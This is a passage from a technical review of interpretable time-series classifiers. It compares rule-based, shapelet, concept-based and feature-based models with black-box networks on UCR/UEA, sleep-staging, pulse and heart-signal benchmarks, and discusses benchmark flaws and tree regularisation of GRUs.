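| Model | Average of ten runs | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Random forest | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Logic network | 78.7% | 81.1% |
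| Ordinary neural network | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| Single decision tree | 72.3% | 74.9% |

The average column is fairer because the other column reports each model's best run, chosen by test score. MultiRocket, a successor of ROCKET that extracts tens of thousands of features from the raw series, reached 85.1%.

These results nearly separate the two sources of an accuracy gap described earlier, the change of input and the restriction to rules. The average logic network was 6.4 points below MultiRocket but only 0.8 points below the best black box on the same features. Most of the gap therefore came with the change from raw series to 40 features, although MultiRocket also uses a different classifier and its score may come from its best runs. The single decision tree, using the same features, scored another 6.4 points below the logic network, so a study that tested only the tree would have made readable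 models look much less accurate.

The logic network fell further behind the other models when a dataset had many classes, and caught up when there were more training series per class. The second result is contrary to a simple statistical argument, which would predict that rules do relatively well with little data. The difficulty of searching a huge number of possible circuits probably explains part of the logic network's remaining gap. On one earthquake dataset, its average run scored 64.3% and its best run 71.8%.

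Some of the trained networks are small enough to read. One network, trained on a freezer dataset, used eight features and had a balanced accuracy of 99.8%. The average network is probably much larger. In the best runs, it needed about 55,000 elementary hardware operations per prediction, compared with about 900 for a decision tree. This count includes the arithmetic for thresholds and votes, so it is only a rough guide to the number of rules.

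### Shapelet classifiers

A shapelet is a short shape that is characteristic of a class, such as a steep fall in a heartbeat's voltage. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, built a classifier that learns such shapes and tests whether they occur. It slides each shapelet along the series, finds the closest match at distance d, and converts the distance into a score:

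p = exp(−(εd)²)

A perfect match scores 1. With ε = 1, a distance of 0.3 scores 0.91 and a distance of 1.5 scores 0.11. A weighted sum of the scores determines the class. In the paper's example, heartbeats from patients with reduced blood flow to the heart should contain a downward shape and lack an upward one. If the weights for this diagnosis are +1.5 for the downward shape and −1.3 for the upward one, and the shapes score 0.91 and 0.11, the total is 1.5 × 0.91 − 1.3 × 0.11 = 1.22, which favors the diagnosis.

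A person can plot each shapelet over the signal and check the match. But the model learns shapelets of six lengths for every channel, so with five per length and nine channels, there would be 270 to check. A training penalty pushes most weights towards zero, though the reader still has to add up contributions, as in a scorecard, and the model identifies some classes mainly by the absence of certain shapes.

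The model also keeps only the best match for each shapelet, so it loses how often the shapelet occurs and when, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Like a convolutional network that keeps only each filter's largest value, it cannot detect whether one short shape came before another unless a longer shapelet covers both.

On the 30 UEA datasets, the shapelet model had an average accuracy of 72.6% and a plain convolutional network 74.6%. A hybrid that relies more on the convolutional network when the shapelet model has low confidence reached 76.0%, but shapelets only partly explain its decisions. On hospital records, where the task was to predict death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, the shapelet model was 65.8% accurate, the network 69.3% and the hybrid 70.3%.

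### ConceptTime and SEA-Net

Two neural classifiers from 2026 let people inspect part of the computation. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptTime, which starts with a transformer that forecasts the next value at every step. A program cuts the series where the forecast errors are largest, describes each segment by statistics about the forecasts and their errors, and sorts the segments into a few dozen types called concepts. A second, smaller transformer predicts the label from the sequence of concepts.

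ConceptTime averaged 71.8% on ten UEA datasets, compared with 75.4% for TSLANet, the best black box in the study, and 73.8% for MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET. It slightly outperformed every black box on recordings of epileptic seizures (98.4% against 98.3% for MiniRocket) but trailed MiniRocket by 8 points on both phone-sensor activity data and sleep recordings.

People can look at typical segments of each concept and see, for example, that one concept is common during seizures. But they cannot see which sequence of concepts leads to which label, because the labels come from a transformer. The concepts also depend on the forecasting network. When Abeywickrama and colleagues described phone-sensor segments by their raw shape instead of by averages of the forecasts and their uncertainty, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Reducing the vocabulary from 128 concepts to 32 lowered accuracy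 by at most 2.2 points on the three datasets they examined.

*SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) presents a small convolutional network that shows which time steps contributed to a decision. The network has 41,324 parameters and widely spaced filters like those of a TCN. At every step it computes a score for each class, and the average of the highest scores decides the label. The highlighted steps are therefore part of the computation rather than a post-hoc explanation.

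However, a marked step, like a post-hoc highlight, shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. Based on the filters' published widths and spacings, the score at one step can also depend on more than 600 surrounding steps, which is longer than a typical archive series. A marked step's score may therefore depend on values far away from it.

On 85 UCR datasets, SEA-Net averaged 81.0%. MILLET, an earlier network of the same kind with ten times as many parameters, has a published average of 84.5%, but it averaged 82.7% when Rehman and Mondal retrained it with their own, shorter procedure. A wider SEA-Net reached 82.9%, so most of the smaller version's shortfall against the retrained MILLET came from its size.

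Only the synthetic web-traffic data allowed the highlighted steps to be checked against known answers, because a generator had placed the decisive pattern in a known window. SEA-Net ranked the right steps higher than the retrained MILLET did, scoring 0.765 against 0.681 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison also revealed a problem with a common measure of explanation quality, which removes the highlighted steps and records how far the model's output falls. Training MILLET for longer multiplied this measure by 4.9, even though its ranking of the right steps became slightly worse. The longer training had made the network more confident, so each removal changed its output more.

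### Which black box sets the ceiling

The table compares each classifier with the strongest black box in the same study. MILLET counts as a black box here even though it highlights time steps. The table leaves out the hybrid from the shapelet study (76.0%) because it contains the shapelet model. The logic network's score is an average over ten runs.

| Classifier | Datasets | Score | Strongest black box in the study | Gap |
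|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLE | 10 UEA | 64% | HIVE-COTE 2.0, 79% | 15 points |
| Logic network | 51 UCR | 78.7% | MultiRocket, 85.1% | 6.4 points |
| ConceptTime | 10 UEA | 71.8% | TSLANet, 75.4% | 3.5 points |
| SEA-Net | 85 UCR | 81.0% | MILLET (published), 84.5% | 3.5 points |
| Shapelet model | 30 UEA | 72.6% | Plain convolutional network, 74.6% | 2.0 points |

The scores are not comparable between rows, because the datasets differ and the logic network's figure is balanced accuracy. The gaps are not fully comparable either. The shapelet model has the smallest gap, but its study did not include HIVE-COTE 2.0 or any version of ROCKET as a baseline. The choice of convolutional network also affects accuracy. In the published MILLET results on 84 UCR datasets, the version built on a plain convolutional network averaged 82.8%, and the version built on InceptionTime, a larger design, averaged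 84.3%.

An LSTM is probably a weaker baseline still. In *ExplainTS*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2026) trained a ConvLSTM, an LSTM that uses convolutions inside its gates, on 103 UCR and UEA tasks. They report that it generally scored below the top archive methods, even though they had excluded datasets on which training failed. They used the same design and 25 passes through the data for every task, without tuning, so a tuned LSTM might do better. Researchers who work with the archives rarely try LSTMs. Middlehurst and colleagues found 155 peer-reviewed papers since 2019 that introduced a new classifier for multivariate series, and they labelled only five of those classifiers as recurrent networks.

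In the earlier comparisons, the decision tree for newborns' breaths and the small automata for event sequences came close to an LSTM on some tasks. But nobody tested the leading archive methods on the same data, and one of them might have beaten both the LSTM and the rule-based model.

On the UCR archive, the leader in late 2026 is still HIVE-COTE 2.0, which dates from 2021. The September 2026 comparison in *CADENCE* repeated every test on 30 different splits and gave these averages over 109 datasets:

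| Classifier | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | 88.95% | 6.22 |
| CADENCE | 88.64% | 8.26 |
| Hydra+MultiRocket | 88.18% | 7.67 |
| MultiRocket (largest version) | 88.00% | 8.03 |

The difference between HIVE-COTE 2.0 and CADENCE was not statistically significant. *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026) also names HIVE-COTE 2.0 as the most accurate method, but calls it impractical for most uses because training it on the whole archive takes more than 300 hours.

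HIVE-COTE 2.0 combines four groups of non-neural classifiers, based on shapelets, statistics over intervals, counts of recurring patterns, and random convolutional filters. A person could understand many of these features individually, but the combination is unreadable, mainly because it contains so many of them. It is unclear how much accuracy a small, well-chosen subset would keep.

### What the averages hide

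An archive average can also be a poor guide to real tasks. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and found that in 52 of them, the label does not correspond to a real prediction problem. One dataset contains airway pressure recordings from an experiment on detecting bleeding in pigs, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. In another, the task is to identify on which of two dates a person's heartbeat was recorded. Only 38 of the 128 datasets are real tasks on data measured over time. Many of the others contain light spectra or outlines of objects in images, which are ordered but not measured over time.

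In 41 datasets, the test data are not independent of the training data. In PowerCons, for instance, 67 of the 180 test series are exact copies of training series, so a classifier can classify them correctly by memorizing the training data. In the crop dataset, copies make up 16% of the test series. r-STSF beat ROCKET on that dataset by 2.7 points, a lead small enough that the copies could account for it. For 65 datasets, Swelam and colleagues lacked the information to check whether the same people or recording sessions appear in both the training and test data.

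Most archive series are also cut to length, and many are aligned so that the same event happens at about the same step. In a study cited by Swelam and colleagues, shuffling the time steps of every series in the same way barely changed accuracy on about a third of 112 datasets, so the classifiers did not need the order of events there. Alignment helps readable models that test fixed time intervals, such as r-STSF. But on a live signal, a condition on steps 30 to 40 would fail if the event came 20 steps later.

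Short series may hide an advantage of networks. Across the 103 tasks in *ExplainTS*, the median length is 235 steps and the shortest series have only 8. In the comparison of automata and LSTMs on event data, the LSTM was clearly ahead only on the datasets with the longest sequences. Small datasets could put large networks at a disadvantage, because these networks may need more examples than the datasets provide. The median task in *ExplainTS* has 553 series, including both training and test data. The default split of AtrialFibrillation has only 15 test series, so a single mistake changes accuracy by almost 7 points.

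Some recordings count more than once in the average. The archive lists the three axes of one set of hand gestures as separate datasets, AllGestureWiimoteX, Y and Z. r-STSF was 12 to 13 points less accurate than InceptionTime on each, so what is arguably one weakness lowered its average three times.

Because the splits are fixed, researchers have published scores on the same test series for years, and methods that happen to suit those series are more likely to be published and copied. Repeating the test on new random splits, as *CADENCE* does, makes the results depend less on any single split, but the datasets stay the same. The Multiverse archive now includes some datasets with millions of series and others with tens of thousands of time steps, where small samples and short series would no longer limit the networks. The published results for STELLE, the logic networks, the shapelet model,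 ConceptTime and SEA-Net all come from much smaller data.

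## Experiments that change the features

In Yue and Jha's study of logic networks, most of the accuracy gap with the best black-box model appeared when a table of 40 features replaced the raw series. If the features caused that gap, better features should shrink it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on sleep recordings, and also on pulse signals, heart signals and a synthetic stream of events.

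### 1,048 features for sleep staging

A sleep clinic records brain waves (EEG), eye movements and muscle activity overnight. A trained scorer then labels each 30-second epoch of the recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three other sleep stages, from light (N1) to deep (N3). By 2022, most research on automatic scoring used neural networks. In *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) asked whether simpler models could do as well with good features.

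They used existing software libraries to compute 131 numbers from a stretch of two EEG signals, one eye signal and one muscle signal. These include the strength of slow waves relative to the whole signal, the number of times the signal crosses zero, and several measures of irregularity. Because the right label also depends on the surrounding minutes, they computed the 131 numbers over the 30-second epoch itself, two 60-second windows and one 90-second window, which gives 524 features. They then added the 131 numbers from each of the two epochs before and the two after, which gives another 524. These 1,048 features summarize 75,000 measurements.

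Van Der Donckt and colleagues trained logistic regression and boosted trees on this table, without tuning either model or selecting features. They always tested on people whose recordings were not in the training data. The next table compares their best macro-F1 on each dataset with that of a network trained on the same dataset. The network score for SC-78 comes from a later paper by Hossain and Kshirsagar (2026), in *NanoSleep*.

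| Dataset | Nights | Best feature model | Network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF SC-20 | 40 | 0.810 | XSleepNet2, 0.809 | −0.1 points |
| Sleep-EDF ST | 44 | 0.795 | RobustSleepNet, 0.786 | −0.9 points |
| Sleep-EDF SC-78 | 153 | 0.775 | TinySleepNet, 0.782 | 0.7 points |
| MASS SS3 | 62 | 0.817 | SimpleSleepNet, 0.847 | 3.0 points |

The 0.810 on SC-20 comes from boosted trees trained on 58 other people, so it is not directly comparable with XSleepNet2's score. Logistic regression trained within SC-20 scored 0.809, the same as XSleepNet2, but it also used the muscle signal, which XSleepNet2 did not. Without that signal, it scored 0.803. RobustSleepNet did better than the feature models on both small datasets (0.817 and 0.810) when its developers first trained it on other sleep recordings. Most of the earlier papers give no results for individual people, so Van Der Donckt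 and colleagues could not test whether any of these differences are statistically significant.

Even so, a linear model came within one point of good networks on three of the four datasets, which suggests that the 1,048 features miss little useful information in the raw signal. The exception is MASS, where the gap is 3 points. More data alone doesn't explain this, because SC-78 has three times as many epochs and a smaller gap.

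Networks have since overtaken the feature models of 2022. NanoSleep, a TCN with about 350,000 parameters that uses one EEG channel, reached a macro-F1 of 0.821 on SC-20 and 0.798 on SC-78, which is 1.1 and 2.3 points higher. But alongside its learned filters, NanoSleep also uses computed features, namely the power in four frequency bands and several measures of irregularity and complexity. When Hossain and Kshirsagar removed these, the macro-F1 on SC-20 fell to 0.779, which is 3 points below the logistic regression. Replacing the TCN layers with an LSTM lowered it only about half as much, to 0.798. Tuning each reduced version separately might have recovered part of these losses.

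### The same classifier with different inputs

Comparing logistic regression with a network changes the model as well as the input. In *SpecBraM*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed, training the same kind of logistic regression on four descriptions of the same EEG epochs. Two were computed features, and two came from the internal values of a transformer pretrained on 2,388 hours of unlabelled EEG. The scores are balanced accuracies on two sleep datasets.

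| Input to the logistic regression | ISRUC | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Power in five frequency bands | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Finer spectrum plus measures of shape and irregularity | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| Transformer pretrained to reconstruct the waveform | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Transformer pretrained to predict band power | 79.2% | 74.3% |

Richer computed features added 2.2 points on ISRUC and 4.0 on HMC. The better transformer added another 2.8 and 2.0, but only about one point on each dataset when the classifier had 1% of the labels. Training the whole transformer on the sleep labels raised the scores to 81.1% and 76.7%. That version also processed 20 epochs at a time, so part of its gain may come from information in the surrounding epochs rather than a better description of each one.

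*NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of pretrained EEG networks, gives more direct evidence about the role of the surrounding minutes. Replacing the linear classifier on top of the pretrained networks with a small LSTM largely closed their gap to networks trained specifically for sleep staging. Van Der Donckt and colleagues had supplied similar context by hand, through the longer windows and neighboring epochs.

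A second study with a fixed classifier found a larger effect of features on ISRUC. In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), logistic regression had a macro-F1 of 0.661 with band energies alone and 0.752 with 63 kinds of named feature. Three pretrained networks fine-tuned on the task scored between 0.778 and 0.792. The better features closed roughly 70% to 80% of the gap between logistic regression and the networks.

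More features did not always help, however. The same change lowered the AUROC from 88.1 to 84.3 on a seizure-detection task and the macro-F1 from 0.693 to 0.630 on a task of classifying seizure types. The larger set expands to 328 columns, compared with 30 for the band energies, and the researchers used the same fixed penalty on large weights throughout. The extra columns may have made it easier for the classifier to fit chance patterns in the training data.

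When data is limited, computed features can also outperform networks. *FetalSleepNet* (2025) reports this for fetal sleep staging, where networks had only a limited set of raw recordings from which to learn the information the features already contained.

### How far human scorers agree

Small differences between sleep models are hard to interpret because the labels are uncertain. Van Der Donckt and colleagues cite 83% agreement between human scorers and question the value of marginal improvements from complex networks. The figure comes from *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013), in which more than 2,500 scorers labelled 1,800 epochs. On average, 82.6% of their labels matched the majority's choice. Agreement was only 63.0% for N1 and 67.4% for N3, and scorers had particular difficulty with epochs at transitions between stages.

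The 82.6% can be compared with a model's accuracy but not with its macro-F1. On SC-20, logistic regression was 85.7% accurate and XSleepNet2 86.4%, so both matched their dataset's labels more often than scorers in the 2013 program matched the majority. This doesn't show that the models are better than people, because the SC-20 recordings may be easier to score, and a model can learn the habits of the scorers who labelled its training data.

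Agreement between experts varies across studies, so 83% is not a fixed ceiling either. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, two experts agreed on 78.3% of epochs from patients with suspected sleep disorders. Their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.70. A meta-analysis cited in *Polysomnography in Transition* found an overall kappa of 0.76, but only 0.24 for N1. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reports a kappa of 0.93 for three experts who closely followed the same guidelines on recordings from 30 people.

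Disagreement of this size can hide a real gap between two models, as the calculation with flipped labels showed. Testing both models against the consensus of several careful scorers would show whether the near ties on the Sleep-EDF datasets are real.

### Whether a person can read 1,048 inputs

Van Der Donckt and colleagues describe classical models as "not fully white-box" but arguably more interpretable than deep learning. Their logistic regression has one weight per feature for each of the five stages, 5,240 in total. A person could look up any single weight but could not follow a decision by adding up more than a thousand terms for every stage.

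Individual weights are also hard to interpret. The 30-, 60- and 90-second windows overlap, so the table contains many near-copies of the same quantity. If slow-wave power has a weight of +2 over 30 seconds and −1.5 over 60 seconds, the reader can't tell from either weight alone whether slow waves favor deep sleep. Even a sleep technician would probably not be familiar with some features, such as the entropy of the spectrum in 60 bins. The boosted trees are even harder to follow.

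The study is therefore good evidence that computed features contain most of the information that networks use to score sleep, but weak evidence about readable rules. Van Der Donckt and colleagues left out feature selection because it improved accuracy only marginally. A more useful test for readability would measure how much accuracy remains with 10 or 20 features, and whether a short rule list using those features is as accurate.

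### SMoLK and its learned filters

A program can learn features in a form that people can inspect, rather than use features chosen in advance. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) built such a model, SMoLK, in *Sparse learned kernels for interpretable and efficient medical time series processing*. It has a single layer of filters that slide along the signal, as in a TCN, but their outputs go straight into a weighted sum instead of into more layers.

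Suppose a filter has the weights −1, 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, and the signal is 0, 0, 3, 0, 0. At its three possible positions, the filter gives −3, 6 and −3, and adding the bias gives −4, 5 and −4. SMoLK sets negative values to zero, which leaves 0, 5 and 0. To classify a whole recording, it averages these values (1.67) and multiplies the average by the filter's weight for each class. If the weight for one class is 0.6, this spike adds 1.0 to that class's score. SMoLK adds the contributions of the other filters in the same way and predicts the class with the highest total.

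Chen and colleagues tried versions with 12, 72 and 384 filters. Their first task was to mark the parts of a wearable sensor's pulse signal that movement had corrupted. Because this task labels every moment rather than the whole sequence, they used the Dice score, which is the F1 score for the marked moments. All the models in the table were trained on DaLiA's training set. TROIKA is the hardest test because the people in it were running on a treadmill.

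| Model | Parameters | DaLiA | WESAD | TROIKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segade, a deep convolutional network | 2.3 million | 87.3 | 91.1 | 80.5 |
| Tiny-PPG, a compact deep network | 85,900 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 82.5 |
| SMoLK, 384 filters | 45,300 | 86.9 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| SMoLK, 72 filters | 8,500 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 80.7 |
| SMoLK, 12 filters | 1,400 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 68.9 |

The largest SMoLK scored within a point of Tiny-PPG on all three datasets, so stacking many layers seems to add little on this task. But only the smallest version is easy to inspect, since its 12 filters fit on one page. That version scored 5 to 14 points below Tiny-PPG.

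The second task was to sort 10-second heart recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and other rhythms. Chen and colleagues trained the models on one public collection and tested them by cross-validation and, more strictly, on recordings from other hospitals.

| Model | Parameters | F1, cross-validated | F1, other hospitals | AUROC for fibrillation, other hospitals | AUROC for other rhythms, other hospitals |
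|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 16 layers | 6.4 million | 0.741 | 0.567 | 76.1 | 71.0 |
| SMoLK, 384 filters | 47,600 | 0.725 | 0.555 | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| SMoLK, 12 filters | 2,400 | 0.637 | 0.538 | 78.0 | 55.7 |

At the other hospitals, the 12-filter model's F1 score was only 3 points below that of a deep network more than 2,000 times its size. SMoLK recognized atrial fibrillation better than the deep network did, but it was barely better than guessing on the mixed group of other rhythms, where the deep network was clearly better. With 1% of the training data, every version of SMoLK had a higher F1 score (0.40 to 0.42) than the deep network (0.31), though none of these models would be useful to a doctor.

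For the heart task, Chen and colleagues also added the signal's power spectrum to SMoLK's final sum, while the residual network received only the waveform. The spectrum describes rhythm over the whole recording, so it may account for some of SMoLK's lead on atrial fibrillation. It also makes the explanations less complete, because SMoLK's maps show how much each part of the waveform contributed through the filters but leave out the spectrum's contribution.

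In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained a large SMoLK to recognize a heart block defined by a long delay between two waves of the heartbeat, and the maps consistently highlighted that delay. Like other highlights, however, the maps do not give a threshold, such as 200 milliseconds, as a rule would.

Faulty labels may limit the pulse scores too. When Chen and colleagues inspected the recordings on which SMoLK did worst, they concluded that SMoLK was right and the labels were wrong, often because annotators had marked a weak but normal pulse as corrupted. The team looked only at cases of disagreement and knew their model's output, so independent annotators should check this conclusion.

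### Standard measurements from heart recordings

Cardiologists have names for many useful features of a heart recording, such as the durations and heights of particular waves. *Benchmarking Approaches* (Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese, 2024) tested such measurements on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,801 ten-second recordings. A program from the University of Glasgow extracted the measurements, and XGBoost used them to assign each recording to one of five groups: normal, heart attack, conduction problems, enlarged heart muscle, or changes in one segment of the heartbeat. InceptionTime, a convolutional network, took the raw signals as input.

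On recordings that had the measurements, XGBoost had a balanced accuracy of 70.9% and an AUROC of 92.6, compared with 64.4% and 88.2 for InceptionTime. Averaging the two models' predictions gave a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, so the network added nothing useful to the measurements. Bickmann and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier benchmark in which a convolutional network beat classifiers built on automatically extracted features. The difference suggests that measurements designed by specialists can matter more than the number of features.

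InceptionTime may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers searched a large grid of settings for XGBoost but tried only a few for InceptionTime, which they trained for at most 20 passes through the data. InceptionTime's performance varied by more than 6% between runs on the same data, about as much as the gap between the two models, although they reported its best run.

The measurements were also missing for more than half of the recordings. Bickmann and colleagues suggest that the Glasgow program could not find the necessary markers in some abnormal heartbeats, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because 45% of normal recordings had measurements, compared with 45% to 48% in the four abnormal groups. A hospital that relied on these features would need a second model for recordings without them. Using XGBoost for recordings with measurements and InceptionTime for the others gave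 a balanced accuracy of about 68% on the full test set, compared with 66.4% for InceptionTime trained on all the recordings.

XGBoost is not a rule-based model, and Bickmann and colleagues explained its decisions post hoc with SHAP. They did not train a single shallow tree on the same measurements, which would have shown whether the advantage holds for a model that a cardiologist can read.

### TRACTA and labels made by rules

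*TRACTA* (Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark that includes both rule-based models and neural networks. It has 200 generated sequences, each with 96 events such as cyberattacks, supply delays and missile strikes on ports. The pattern detection task is to decide, from the latest eight time steps, whether the events form one of three patterns of wider breakdown.

A fixed knowledge base translates each event into its effects on 20 capabilities, such as port operations and energy supply. Each capability has a level between −1 and 1, where negative values mean damage. At every step, 80% of the old level remains. The program then adds the direct effects of new events and a share of the damage to other capabilities on which this one depends. Suppose port operations stand at −0.5, a new event costs 0.2, and energy supply stands at −0.4 with a weight of 0.3. The new level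 is

0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.72

The series of these levels and direct effects are called knowledge-based trajectories. The table gives macro-F1 for a rule model that uses the trajectories, a GRU that uses the raw events and a GRU that uses the trajectories.

| Label | Rules on trajectories | GRU on raw events | GRU on trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 0.545 | 0.699 | 0.845 |
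| Pattern 2 | 0.758 | 0.711 | 0.846 |
| Pattern 3 | 0.569 | 0.526 | 0.648 |
| Any pattern | 0.679 | 0.681 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.638 | 0.654 | 0.785 |

Rules produced the labels, so anyone who applied the full definitions to the complete sequences would reproduce every label. Pattern 1, for example, requires at least two of four transport and fuel capabilities to fall below set thresholds, such as −0.75 for port operations, along with at least one of two supply capabilities. It also requires events of several kinds, few signs of recovery soon afterwards, and a duration of at least four steps. The rule-based model scored lowest, but its score describes only one simplified set of rules, which Romei de Socio and colleagues picked from a few fixed versions using the training data, and cannot show a limit of rules in general.

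No model could see everything that determines a label, because the recovery condition depends on later events. The GRU on trajectories still had a special advantage, since its inputs include the very levels that the label rules test. Romei de Socio and colleagues state that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the representation, and they list further differences between the two GRUs:

- The trajectories can carry effects from before the eight-step window, while the raw input contains only events inside it.
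- The trajectories draw on the true identities of targets and places, which the raw input replaces with temporary names.
- The raw-event GRU has 110 inputs per event and 120,001 parameters. The other has 40 inputs per step and 130,817 parameters.
- The raw-event GRU could train for at most 18 passes through the data, and the other for 24, with more patience before stopping early.

The test set has only 30 sequences, and some are closely related to training sequences because the generator produced sequences in pairs that share a timetable. The uncertainty ranges of all three models overlap. The 13-point difference between the GRUs still suggests that better inputs help, and the 15-point difference between the rules and the GRU on the same trajectories suggests that the rule set is weak, but neither difference is a precise estimate of the size of these effects.

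### Telling the explanations apart

A rule-based model can perform worse than a sequence network because its features omit useful information, because the rule learner uses good features poorly, or because the label depends on fine temporal detail that no short list of features captures. The first cause may explain why the weighted rules for building permits, which had no feature for order, performed worse. The second explains why the single decision tree performed worse than a logic network on the same 40 features.

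One set of experiments could separate the three causes. Researchers would start with a rule list trained on a table of features and a sequence network trained on the raw signal. They would then make three changes, one at a time: train a black-box model on the same table of features, give the rule list more features, and retrain the network on signals with the fine detail removed. All models would have the same training subjects, the same test subjects and equal effort in tuning.

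For sleep, stripping the detail could mean keeping the strength of every frequency in each 30-second epoch while randomly shifting the waves against one another. This preserves the band powers but destroys short shapes such as the brief bursts that mark stage N2. The network has to be retrained on the altered signals, because otherwise its score could fall merely because they look unfamiliar. The causes predict different results:

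| Main cause | Black box on the rules' features | Rules with more features | Network without fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Still behind the network | Catch up | Loses little |
| Weak rule learner | Matches the network | Gain little | Loses little |
| Fine temporal detail | Still behind the network | Gain little | Loses accuracy |

If the rule learner turns out to be weak, a further test could replace a greedy search with an optimal one and then allow longer rules. If the optimal search closes the accuracy gap at the same rule length, the greedy search caused the gap. If only longer rules close it, the gap comes from keeping the rules short enough to read.

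None of the studies of sleep, pulse or heart signals ran this full set of experiments, but the sleep results best fit the explanation that features were missing. Richer features removed much of the gap when the classifier stayed the same, and pretraining a transformer to predict band power worked better than pretraining it to reproduce the exact waveform. The second result is only indirect evidence, because both transformers received the full waveform as input. These studies used logistic regression, boosted trees and networks, so they did not test whether a weak learner limits the accuracy of readable rules on sleep data.

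Dependence on fine detail is the hardest of the three to establish, because even if a hundred new features fail to improve the rules, another might. Before anyone had plotted the rises in a newborn's outflow, an ineffective effort could also have seemed like a pattern that only a network could detect.

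## Combining rules with a trained network

Good features are hard to invent, but a trained network may already have learned a useful pattern. Researchers have therefore tried to approximate trained networks with rules, to train networks that rules can approximate more easily, and to divide a decision between rules and a network. When the rules only describe a decision that the network made, they can give a wrong explanation for a correct decision.

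### Training a network to resemble a tree

An early attempt trained recurrent networks to behave like small decision trees. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used GRUs, the simplified relatives of the LSTM, which gave a label at every time step instead of one for the whole sequence. Their method, tree regularisation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total cost = prediction error + λ × average path length

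To find the path length, a program records the network's yes-or-no predictions on training data and fits a decision tree to them rather than to the true labels. It then prunes the tree and calculates the average number of tests an example passes through. Suppose one network has an error of 0.30 and an average path of 20 tests, and another has an error of 0.34 and an average path of 6. With λ = 0.01, their total losses are 0.50 and 0.40, so training favors the second network. With λ = 0.001, the losses are 0.320 and 0.346, so training favors the first.

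Ordinary training cannot use this penalty directly. It adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss, but a tiny change either leaves the tree as it was or alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another small network to estimate the path length from the GRU's weights. The estimate changes smoothly, so training can use its slope. On speech recordings, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds when it included updating this estimator, compared with 2,116 seconds under a standard penalty. Because they updated it only every 25 passes, the average was 2,191 seconds per pass.

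### Curves of AUROC against path length

Wu and colleagues varied λ and plotted AUROC, which here runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, against average path length. For a synthetic task, they generated 100 sequences of 50 steps with 14 yes-or-no features, seven of them irrelevant. A step was positive if a particular hidden state was active and the first feature was on. With tree regularisation, the GRU had an AUROC near 0.9 at a path length of 10. With L1 or L2 regularisation, the standard penalties on large weights, it reached that score only at path lengths above 25.

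The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with tree regularisation than with those penalties on real data, at the path lengths where tree regularisation helped. The last column gives the fidelity of the trees.

| Task | Path length | Gain in AUROC | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of intensive-care patients with sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 | 81–93% |
| Low immune-cell count in HIV patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
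| Poor adherence to HIV treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |
| Consonants such as "b" and "g" in speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 | 85% |

Wu and colleagues also trained standalone decision trees on the true labels, varying the leaf size to obtain different path lengths. They report that these trees were noticeably less accurate than the regularised networks. But each curve for a GRU combines the AUROC of the network with the path length of the tree that copies it. A point at 0.9 and 10 tests therefore represents a network with an AUROC of 0.9 and a copied tree with an average path of 10 tests, and the tree's own AUROC may be different. The networks also have the advantage of continuous scores. Someone who wants to use rules alone would need to compare the copied tree with the standalone tree, scoring both on the true labels.

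The trees are far from exact copies of the networks. For deaths in hospital among sepsis patients, the tree and the network disagreed on almost one prediction in five, although the fidelity figures come from slightly smaller networks than most of the curves. The trees' inputs may explain part of the disagreement. The tree that Wu and colleagues show for the synthetic task tests only features from a single time step, so it could not represent a condition such as "A before B" even if the network had learned it.

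The trees were still useful for inspection. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure, so the team suspected that the data lacked important variables. However, one specialist's opinion is limited evidence, and paths of 20 to 30 tests are long for a person to follow. Seven of 10 repeated runs on the synthetic task produced trees with exactly the same structure.

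A network can also correct a simpler model instead of replacing it. Wu and colleagues combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each time step to one of a few states that a person can inspect. When predicting mechanical ventilation, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, whereas the GRU alone needed 60.

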